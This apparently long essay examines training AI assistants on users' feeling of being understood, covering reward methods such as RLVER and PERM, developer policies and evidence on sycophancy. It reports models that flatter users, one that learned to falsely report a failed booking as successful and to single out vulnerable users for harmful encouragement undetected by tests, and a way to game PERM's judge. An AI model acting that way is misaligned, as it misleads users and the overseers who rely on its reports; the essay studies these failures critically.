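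Objective list theories are the most favourable to Kreitmair. If the list of things that are good for people includes mutual recognition or a real relationship, users don't get that good from feeling understood by an AI assistant, however much they enjoy the conversation. The list can also include pleasure, so the feeling may still have some value.

The difficulty is that such theories can imply that something benefits a person who doesn't care about it. *Artificial Persons* (2026), another work on the welfare of AI systems, reports that some philosophers doubt this is possible, while others, such as Richard Arneson, reject the doubt. The dispute applies to real people, such as someone who has had enough of other people's judgement and is content to confide in a chatbot.

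### Does the feeling depend on deception?

Montemayor and colleagues call simulated empathy manipulative because it triggers social responses in the recipient when nobody is there to share the emotion. Interviews that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 weaken this charge. Almost all of the 21 chatbot users they interviewed described AI empathy as programmed imitation. They still valued chatbots that went beyond repeating their words, remembered details or picked up feelings they hadn't mentioned. So they could value a chatbot's understanding without believing that it cared.

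But what people believe in an interview may differ from what they feel during a conversation. One participant said that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, because this is more comforting. A person can choose to do that, as readers of novels do, but an AI may also advise them on real decisions, such as whether to invite their sister to a birthday.

We also can't learn much about users in general from the interviews. Cao and colleagues selected only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and all were adults who could explain what they thought it was. Montemayor and colleagues are especially concerned about people with dementia, who may believe the empathy is real. They would rather use AI to connect these people with others, or arrange supervised visits with real pets.

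A user can also know that an assistant doesn't care and still be wrong about whether it has understood them. Cao and colleagues' participants inferred understanding from cues such as remembered details and insightful questions. Training on felt understanding would reward such cues whether or not the assistant had the situation right. In Quan and colleagues' study, users' ratings barely tracked the agent's errors. Labeling the assistant as an AI corrects a false belief about who is replying, but not a false belief about having been understood.

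Users who know the understanding is simulated are still affected by it. Participants told chatbots more sensitive things because the chatbots seemed to understand them and were helpful. Some worried about where that information went.

An assistant can at least avoid encouraging false beliefs about its feelings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, note that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician who feels. For example, an assistant can tell the woman "That must have hurt," which may well be true of her, without making a claim about itself, as "my heart aches for you" does.

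### When there is no one else

Many people don't have an attentive friend to turn to. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes people turning to AI when they feel unable or unwilling to ask others for support. An assistant is always available, doesn't judge them and doesn't make them feel like a burden.

A widower who works nights in a town where he knows nobody may have to wait months for a therapist. At four in the morning, his only alternative to an assistant is silence. On a hedonist view, the comfort is a clear gain. If he wants a person to care about him, the assistant can't satisfy that desire, but it would go unmet without the assistant too. He also doesn't lose a relationship by talking to the assistant, because he had nobody else to talk to.

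Kreitmair considers a version of this objection and answers that staff shortages don't oblige health systems to offer inadequate encounters, since there may be other solutions. That is a reasonable answer for a hospital, but it doesn't help the widower tonight. The measured relief from loneliness, even if short-lived, is a good reason to let him have the assistant.

It is a weaker reason to train the assistant to maximise the feeling. The widower benefits from an assistant that listens well, but he may also need help finding company. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues note that people mainly call crisis helplines to have someone to talk to, and warn that some repeat callers could get worse if only a bot answered. Developers usually train one model for many users, including people like the woman whose sister has already sent two messages.

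### Who decides what users want?

If users say they want an assistant that makes them feel understood, it seems paternalistic for designers to overrule them. OpenAI faced this objection in 2025. Nautilus reports that users revolted when the company made ChatGPT less "effusively agreeable", complaining that it sounded like a robot. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reversed the change and wrote that if people want ChatGPT to "act like a friend", it should.

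The objection is reasonable because adults are usually entitled to their own tastes in conversation. Designers can also be wrong about what is good for people, and a company that decides which feelings its users ought to have claims a lot of authority.

But what people want in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection. At nine in the evening, the woman wants to hear that she was right, but the next morning she wants her sister back and might wish the assistant had asked about the two messages. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues make a similar point about therapy patients, who may believe they need practical tools when they need empathic care more, or the reverse. Helping someone get what they want on reflection still respects their wishes.

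*AI Wellbeing* mentions a related distinction by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who holds that only genuine attraction to something contributes to welfare, not a mere disposition to act. If he is right, someone could keep typing or press thumbs-up without getting what they want in the sense that matters for welfare.

A designer could abuse this reply by dismissing any preference they dislike as unconsidered. Developers can guard against this by asking users what they prefer, both before a conversation and some days after it. Some of Cao and colleagues' participants counted challenging a user's opinions, when appropriate, as part of empathy, and participants wanted more control over when and how chatbots express empathy. A setting that lets the woman ask for comfort tonight and frankness tomorrow would respect her choices better than a single reward applied to everyone.

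Training on felt understanding isn't neutral between users' wants either, because the developer has decided that how users feel at the end of a conversation should shape the assistant. The woman had no chance to say whether she would rather feel understood or be on speaking terms with her sister.

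## How can an assistant be trained on this feeling, and do developers do it?

Researchers have trained small language models to improve a simulated user's mood, with large gains on their own tests. Companies haven't disclosed whether they do the same with the assistants they sell. But the ordinary ratings companies collect probably already reward the feeling of being understood, even if nobody asks users about it.

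### Training on a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning takes a great many practice replies, and asking a person how understood they felt after each one would be slow and expensive. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a language model play the user instead. The team works at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and it trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Each practice conversation goes as follows:

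1. The simulated user starts with a persona (such as age, job, hobbies and way of speaking), a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that it must not reveal.
2. The model in training replies to the simulated user's message.
3. The simulator works out whether the reply fits the goal and the hidden intention, and how the character would feel about it. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
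4. The simulator writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the score reaches 0 or 100 or the conversation hits a limit on its length.
5. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

Suppose the character is the woman who quarrelled with her sister, and her score is 50. The assistant writes that her anger makes sense, and the score rises by 8. Then it asks whether her sister knows about the hospital trips, and the score falls by 5. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.53.

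The Tencent team calls this reward "verifiable", a word usually used for rewards in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. A reader can inspect the reasoning behind each change in this score, but there is no real woman whose feelings could confirm the score. The team does cite earlier work in which these scores correlated strongly with results from Barrett-Lennard's questionnaire.

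The score isn't quite an estimate of felt understanding, either. The simulator's instructions define emotion as how much the character enjoys and is engaged in the conversation, so a funny reply could raise the score without showing any understanding of the situation. But the character thanks the assistant and says goodbye when the score reaches 100, so the training doesn't reward prolonging the conversation.

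The hidden intentions largely determine which replies the reward favours. The 500 training scenarios contain eight kinds.

| What the simulated user wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and growth | 66 |
| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
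| Analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 |

This variety is a strength of the method, because flattery alone shouldn't satisfy a user who wants critical analysis. But all eight kinds reward the model for giving users what they wanted when they started talking. The soothing reply earns more if the woman wants to hear that she is not at fault, and the probing reply earns more if she wants to reflect on her own part in the quarrel. Whether she was at fault and whether she would miss her sister affect the reward only by affecting what she wants.

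The researchers also told the model that it was chatting with a friend and that its goal was "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". Making the relationship closer goes well beyond making someone feel understood. The reward doesn't measure closeness directly, but the instruction encourages the model to try replies that build attachment, and training reinforces those that also raise the score.

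### What the training changed

The table shows results for the team's best version, which writes out its thoughts before each reply. The first row shows the result on the Sentient Benchmark, the team's main test, which uses 100 new scenarios with simulated users.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (0 to 100) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat with simulated users (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 62.1 |
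| Mathematics problems, MATH500 (%) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming problems, LiveCodeBench (%) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following precise instructions, IFEval (%) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

On emotional support, the trained model nearly matched Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's other abilities hardly changed. It solved six fewer of the 500 mathematics problems, which could easily be chance.

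It is less clear how much we can learn about real users from the score of 79.2. The same kind of simulator, running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, was used to both train and grade the model, and the test scenarios had the same eight kinds of hidden intention as the training scenarios. The model may have learned what people in distress need, or which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly when simulating a person in distress.

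A later comparison suggests that a lot of the gain was specific to the simulator. The PERM paper, which introduced the reward based on the empathy cycle, tested Tencent's trained model on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence judged by a different language model. The trained model scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model. EQ-Bench3 covers more than comforting people, and the paper was comparing a rival method with its own. Still, a gain of 66 points with the simulator and less than 2 on EQ-Bench3 is a big discrepancy.

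The Tencent team also tried training with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and responded well to only 33% of the supportive strategies tested, compared with 52% for the standard user. The resulting model did worse, scoring 66.4 on the usual test. Even on a test with demanding users, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the model trained with the standard user.

The researchers attribute this result to reserved users giving a weak model too little feedback to learn from, which is plausible. But they note that the standard user may respond well to general encouragement that misses what the user wanted. A developer who picks the simulator that produces the highest scores could therefore train on simulated users who are easier to please than real ones.

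Training also shifted the model from mostly offering solutions to focusing strongly on empathy. Praise became much more common, and what the researchers call "deep empathy" rose about eightfold. Advice remained rare, although it improved the simulated user's mood more when the model did give it.

The category of deep empathy deserves some suspicion. It includes recognising an intention the user hasn't stated, which is close to accurate understanding. But it also includes agreeing with the user's view through self-disclosure, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. A language model has no personal life to draw on, so any such story would be made up. The team doesn't report how much of the eightfold rise came from each type.

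### Rewarding understanding as well as reception

The reward in *PERM* is harder to satisfy with pleasant words alone. Wang and colleagues, a different team from Tencent's despite the shared surname, have the model write a short analysis of the user's feelings and needs before it replies. A language model then acts as three judges. One scores the analysis for resonation, one scores the reply for expression, and one scores reception by estimating how supported and understood the user would feel. Each score ends up between 0 and 1, and the researchers combine them with a harmonic mean:

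Empathy score = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A fourth judge, the bystander, scores whether the reply is clear, accurate and free of repetition and flattery. A perfect bystander score of 1 changes nothing, and anything lower reduces the reward:

Reward = empathy score − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score)

Suppose the judges give the probing reply 0.8 for resonation, 0.9 for expression and only 0.3 for reception, because the reply stings. A plain average would be 0.67. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1.25 + 1.11 + 3.33), or 0.53, because the lowest score counts most. If the reply also rambles and gets a bystander score of 0.6, it loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which leaves a reward of 0.33.

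The harmonic mean also steers training towards improving the lowest score. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.09 to the empathy score, while raising the 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.01. With a plain average, either change would add 0.03.

Now suppose the soothing reply gets 0.3 for resonation because the analysis behind it misses the woman's shame, but 0.9 for expression and 0.8 for reception. These are the other reply's three scores in a different order, so its empathy score is also 0.53. A reward based on reception alone would favour the soothing reply by 0.8 to 0.3. With PERM's reward, the two replies tie on empathy, and the bystander judge's score can break the tie against the flattering one.

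However, the resonation judge reads the analysis and not the reply, which a model could exploit. It could write in its analysis that the woman is ashamed and wants her sister back, then send her the soothing reply anyway. With 0.8 for resonation, 0.9 for expression and 0.8 for reception, its empathy score would be 0.83, well above that of the honest probing reply. Only the bystander penalty would lower its reward, and even a bystander score of 0.6 would leave a reward of 0.63.

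### How well PERM works

Training with PERM raised the same Qwen model's EQ-Bench3 score from 60.1 to 66.6. The researchers then removed one judge at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version of the reward | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| All four judges | 66.6 |
| Without expression | 66.2 |
| Without reception | 65.6 |
| Without the bystander | 64.9 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 |

The judge that scores accurate understanding contributed the most, and removing the one that estimates the user's reaction lowered the score by only a point. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train an assistant to understand people without rewarding it for making them feel understood. But language models did all the scoring, and each version seems to have been trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

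Removing the bystander made the model warmer but worse at combining empathy with practical help. When the researchers weakened or removed this penalty, the model produced "ingratiating or fawning responses" that didn't solve the problem. So a model can learn to flatter users even when a separate judge rewards it for understanding them. Too strong a penalty made the model cautious and slower to learn empathy.

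The team also asked 68 people to choose between pairs of replies to written scenarios. On scenarios like those used in training, participants found PERM's reply more empathic 62.5% of the time when it was paired with the untrained model's, and 50% of the time when it was paired with one from a model trained with a general-purpose reward model. On the harder EQ-Bench3 scenarios, the second figure was 66.7%. The participants rated replies as observers and hadn't written about their own lives, so the study doesn't show that PERM makes users feel more understood.

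One of the paper's examples shows why accuracy is hard to judge with invented users. Emily, a stay-at-home mother, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model replies that this is wonderful. The PERM-trained model calls such moments "both deeply peaceful and a little bittersweet", and the researchers count this as deeper understanding because they take Emily to be exhausted. They can decide what Emily feels because they invented her, but a real user who wrote the same message might simply be enjoying the quiet, and the judge could get that wrong.

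### Fitting the reward to the person, or to the task

Some of the same researchers have since adapted the method to individual users. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they had a language model infer each user's personality from real conversations with chatbots, then generated new requests for support in that user's style. The judge writes scoring criteria for each user before it scores a reply.

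For users with personality types absent from training, the average score from a language-model judge rose from 3.64 to 4.44 out of 5. A second language-model judge, which was not used in training, gave lower scores, but they rose by a similar proportion, from 2.82 to 3.38.

When the researchers gave the trained model another person's memories, its score fell to 3.47, below the untrained model's, so the model was adapting to the information it had about the user. That could help it understand people accurately, since a remark that comforts one person can patronise another. It could also make the model better at pleasing them. If the assistant has a record that the woman hates being contradicted, it may ask more gently about her sister's messages or leave them out. Leaving them out earns a higher reward if the judge predicts that she would find that more satisfying.

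Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used both a user's emotions and a firmer measure, task success, to train systems that help people with tasks such as finding a suitable hotel. After each reply, a simulated user's emotion is scored as +1, 0 or −1, and the reward depends on how this score compares with those that alternative replies would have produced. A separate reward at the end of the conversation depends on whether the task succeeded. Adding the emotional reward improved both task success and users' overall sentiment.

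This pairing works because a program can check whether the hotel meets the user's requirements. For a conversation about a family quarrel, the nearest equivalent would be checking whether the woman and her sister are speaking again next month, and a simulator can't be used to find that out about real people.

### How ordinary ratings reward the feeling

A developer can train on this feeling through ordinary preference comparisons, without a simulated user or an empathy judge. Suppose people compare two replies that contain the same correct advice, and 65% of them prefer the one that makes them feel understood. Developers usually train reward models so that the gap between two replies' scores matches the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Here the gap is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. The reward model has learned to give higher scores to replies that make people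 feel understood, although the raters only judged which reply was better.

If people chose a correct reply over an incorrect one 80% of the time, the gap would be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. In this made-up case, making the user feel understood would count nearly half as much as being correct, though nobody at the company would have chosen that weighting.

The PERM experiments offer some evidence that ordinary preferences work this way. For comparison, the researchers trained the Qwen model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model. Qwen's warmth score rose from 10.4 to 11.6 out of 20, and its overall EQ-Bench3 score rose from 60.1 to 62.3. That is slightly better than Tencent's model did after training on simulated emotions. Feng and colleagues likewise describe training on human preferences as encouraging generally polite or empathetic behaviour.

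Thumbs-up ratings, which helped shape the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, probably strengthen the effect because the recipients themselves give them. Many will have just read a reply about something that upset them. The woman can give the soothing reply a thumbs-up at nine in the evening, but she has no way to record how she feels about it after the birthday.

Developers who train on user feedback almost certainly to some degree reward users' feeling of being understood. It isn't known how much they reward it or what else in the training works against it.

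### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy. Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should also show that it cares about their having other good sources of support.

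Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they add something to their lives and not out of compulsion. This rules out the soothing reply fairly clearly. But the company also wants people to "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off", which is close to what an end-of-conversation rating measures. A developer who trained only toward that goal could still end up with the soothing reply.

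The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that being likeable also drives engagement, attachment and revenue, and that Anthropic doesn't explain in the document how it will reconcile its commercial obligations with its ethical aims. The criticism is fair, because an assistant that sends the woman back to her sister may lose her evening visits. It is a reason to want evidence of how Anthropic trains Claude, but it isn't evidence that the company trains for attachment.

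OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

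The new Spec discusses a case similar to the woman's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not privately decide what the user "really" wants and act on that. This would favour asking the woman about the two messages from the sister over cheering her on or telling her to make up.

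In the same revision, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that the model's manner could follow users' preferences more closely, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains. A user who prefers constant validation could get more of it, unless the guidance on reflection and agency prevents this.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also introduced related benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. After working with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, the company reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted in sensitive conversations. Such benchmarks can show that a model's replies encourage reliance less often, but showing that users have become less reliant would require studying them over time.

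### Rules on emotional dependence

Lawmakers have started to regulate companion chatbots, but mostly by requiring warnings and safeguards. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise think it was human. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must send a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The law doesn't forbid a company from training a chatbot to make users attached to it.

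In December 2025, China's internet regulator went further and proposed rules that would have barred providers of human-like AI services from designing them to replace social contact or make users dependent.

A rule about design goals would be easiest to apply when a developer writes the goal down, as the Tencent researchers did when they told their model to make the relationship closer. It would be much harder to apply to a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings. That model could favour replies that make users dependent even if no one at the company chose dependence as a goal, and the design documents would then contain no evidence of it.

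### What is not public

RLVER, PERM and the personalised version are published experiments on small models. Employees of Tencent and Huawei took part in them, so the companies are evidently interested, but none of the papers describes training a product.

The constitution and the Model Spec are policy documents. Anthropic says its constitution plays "a crucial role in our training process" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*). OpenAI concedes that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports. Neither statement specifies which signals the reward contains or how they are weighted.

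Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any signal used to train ChatGPT or Claude estimates how understood users feel, or whether either company compares candidate models on this feeling before choosing one to release. Both companies' policies are hard to reconcile with maximising the feeling, but they would allow a developer to measure it, set a minimum for it or give it a small weight in the reward. To find out which of these a company does, outsiders would need a list of its reward signals and their weights, and the measurements it uses to choose between models.

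## What happens to a model's honesty and its users' judgement when this feeling is rewarded?

Training an assistant to make users feel understood could leave them worse off, even if the replies that now make users feel most understood also tend to help them most. The closest evidence comes from models trained to sound warm, to score well for empathy or to win users' approval. Most of it suggests such training makes a model less honest unless another part of the training prevents this.

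### How a good sign becomes a bad target

The earlier toy calculation can also include the harm that agreement does. Let the feeling of being understood (*f*) be the sum of real help (*h*) and affirmation of what the person already thinks (*a*), and let affirmation reduce the person's welfare (*w*):

f = h + a

w = h − 0.5a

As before, help and affirmation are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of *f* is then 2, the variance of *w* is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The correlation is 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32. Elliott and colleagues happened to find the same correlation between clients' ratings of a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy.

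A developer who compared existing replies would rightly conclude that feeling understood is a sign of higher welfare. On average, a reply that scores one point higher on feeling understood has half a point more help and half a point more affirmation, so its welfare score is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points higher.

Now suppose the developer trains the assistant to increase the feeling. At first, help and affirmation each rise by 2 points, so feeling rises by 4 and welfare by 1. Then the assistant reaches the limit of how much it can help, perhaps because it knows only what the user has told it, but it can still affirm more. From then on, each extra point of feeling lowers welfare by half a point, so two more points cancel the earlier gain. If training continues, users end up worse off than before it started, although they feel better understood.

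In this model, training benefits users only while more than a third of each gain in feeling understood comes from help. We can't predict from a correlation of 0.32 across existing replies what share of the gain from training will come from help.

The example's half-point penalty for affirmation is invented, and affirmation isn't always harmful. Someone who blames herself for being bullied may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. If affirmation did no harm, training on the feeling would at worst waste effort. The example also assumes that a model runs out of ways to help before it runs out of ways to affirm, and that it can do more of one without doing more of the other.

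### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly, keeping the meaning and facts the same. The new versions expressed more empathy, validated feelings and used more informal language. The researchers then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This training did not reward the models for how users felt.

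Before the training, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the test. Afterwards, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack confirm that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

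The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The first three figures are estimates that control for differences between models and tests. The abstract gives a larger rise of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match the averages in the results.

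This pattern is worrying for an assistant that people turn to when they are upset. The warm models did worst when the user was sad or mistaken, and the woman who quarrelled with her sister may be both. However, the tests used questions with answers that researchers could check, which a family quarrel does not have. Ibrahim and colleagues found only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too much when giving personal advice.

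The researchers ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Three models trained on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. Instructing models to be warm, without training them to be, also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

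Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on broad tests of knowledge, and all five did on mathematics. Tencent's model also kept its scores in mathematics and programming after training on a simulated user's mood, but that isn't very reassuring, because a model can keep those abilities and still become more likely to tell a sad user that a false belief is true.

### Was warmth the cause?

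In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from retraining a model on chat logs, whatever their tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public source to train two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites. The table averages the results for the three models.

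| Test | Accuracy lost with original replies (points) | Accuracy lost with warm rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| General knowledge | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Medical questions | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Training on the original replies lowered the model's test scores about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think this is because long chats differ from the single factual questions in the tests, so a model that adapts to the chats gets worse at the questions.

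This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models learned from the same kind of chats and mostly kept their accuracy. But a concise style may itself help a model stay accurate, so neither comparison shows how much of the damage comes from warmth. The table also leaves out the sad and mistaken users for whom Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gaps. Shi and colleagues did test for sycophancy, but the untrained models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth to make them worse.

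The second experiment used 4,803 training examples that were more similar to the tests. Uniformly warm training now did little harm to most scores. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The experiment had no version with a neutral tone, so some of the drop could again come from retraining. Still, it is hard to conclude from these results that warmth played no part.

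Shi and colleagues also report the test closest to rewarding felt understanding. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that the Tencent and PERM researchers trained, with a reward based mainly on empathy, plus terms for length and reply quality. The model's empathy rose, but its factual recall and honesty about its beliefs fell, and it became slightly more sycophantic. The result is preliminary because it comes from one training run with one small model, but it suggests that a reward for empathy can reduce honesty even when the reward includes a term for quality.

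### What affirmation does to users

A model that affirms people too much may do harm if they heed it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people do heed such a model, and that they like it better.

The researchers first compared people with 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. On 2,000 posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong by a Reddit community, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be in percentage points, because it matches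 the average difference across the three sets of requests.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the Reddit community had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed ratings on seven-point scales.

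| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The top two rows show harm to users' judgement and the bottom two show approval. Training on any rating like those in the bottom rows would make users less likely to make up with the other person. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.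 The soothing reply likewise leaves out the sister's two messages.

In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves, rather than sycophantic replies making them more certain. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one exchange, so their results can't show what happens to friendships over weeks. They also didn't ask people how understood they felt.

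Newer models may favour users less. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) described similar Reddit conflicts to models twice, once in the writer's own words and once from a neutral third person's point of view. They scored each case 1 if the model blamed the writer less when the writer was asking, 0 if it blamed the writer more, and 0.5 if its judgement stayed the same. An average of 0.5 means the model was no more lenient overall when the writer was asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

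This test is narrower than Cheng and colleagues' comparison with people, since a model that is too lenient to everyone would still score 0.5. But the result is a good sign, because it suggests developers can train capable models not to take the user's side merely because the user is the one asking.

### When users' approval was the signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave users' approval more influence over the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

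OpenAI believes that the update's new reward for thumbs ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Rewarding felt understanding could therefore cause the same problem even if it is only one of several training targets.

The checks before release failed in a similar way, because OpenAI relied on users' approval to check the model as well as to train it. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' response. Afterwards, it added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

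We can't tell from this account how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations.

In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model solely to win approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Some of these users wanted support for taking drugs or committing violence, and the model learned to encourage them. In another scenario, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. The user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

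The most troubling result came from a version of the therapy scenario in which only 2% of users were vulnerable and the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Average welfare can rise despite this harm. For example, if 2% of users lose 4 points each and the other 98% gain 0.1, the average rises by about 0.02.

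Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual about the manipulative models. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data with another language model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. However, the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and described the vulnerable ones in ways that hinted they were gullible or overdependent. The experiment shows what a model can learn from bad feedback, but doesn't estimate how often real users provide it.

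In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at real ratings and used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

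Many of the cases resemble the soothing reply. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they deserved better, after hearing only one side. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people think or feel. Assuring the woman that her sister doesn't value her would be a claim of this kind.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower than average when there were signs that a user had already acted against their own values, often because the user expressed regret. For example, some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". Users can evidently recognise some harm, but often only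 after they would normally have given a rating.

These ratings don't show that users would have preferred the risky reply to a better one, because nobody rated two replies to the same message. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But if the risk had put users off, it should have lowered the ratings.

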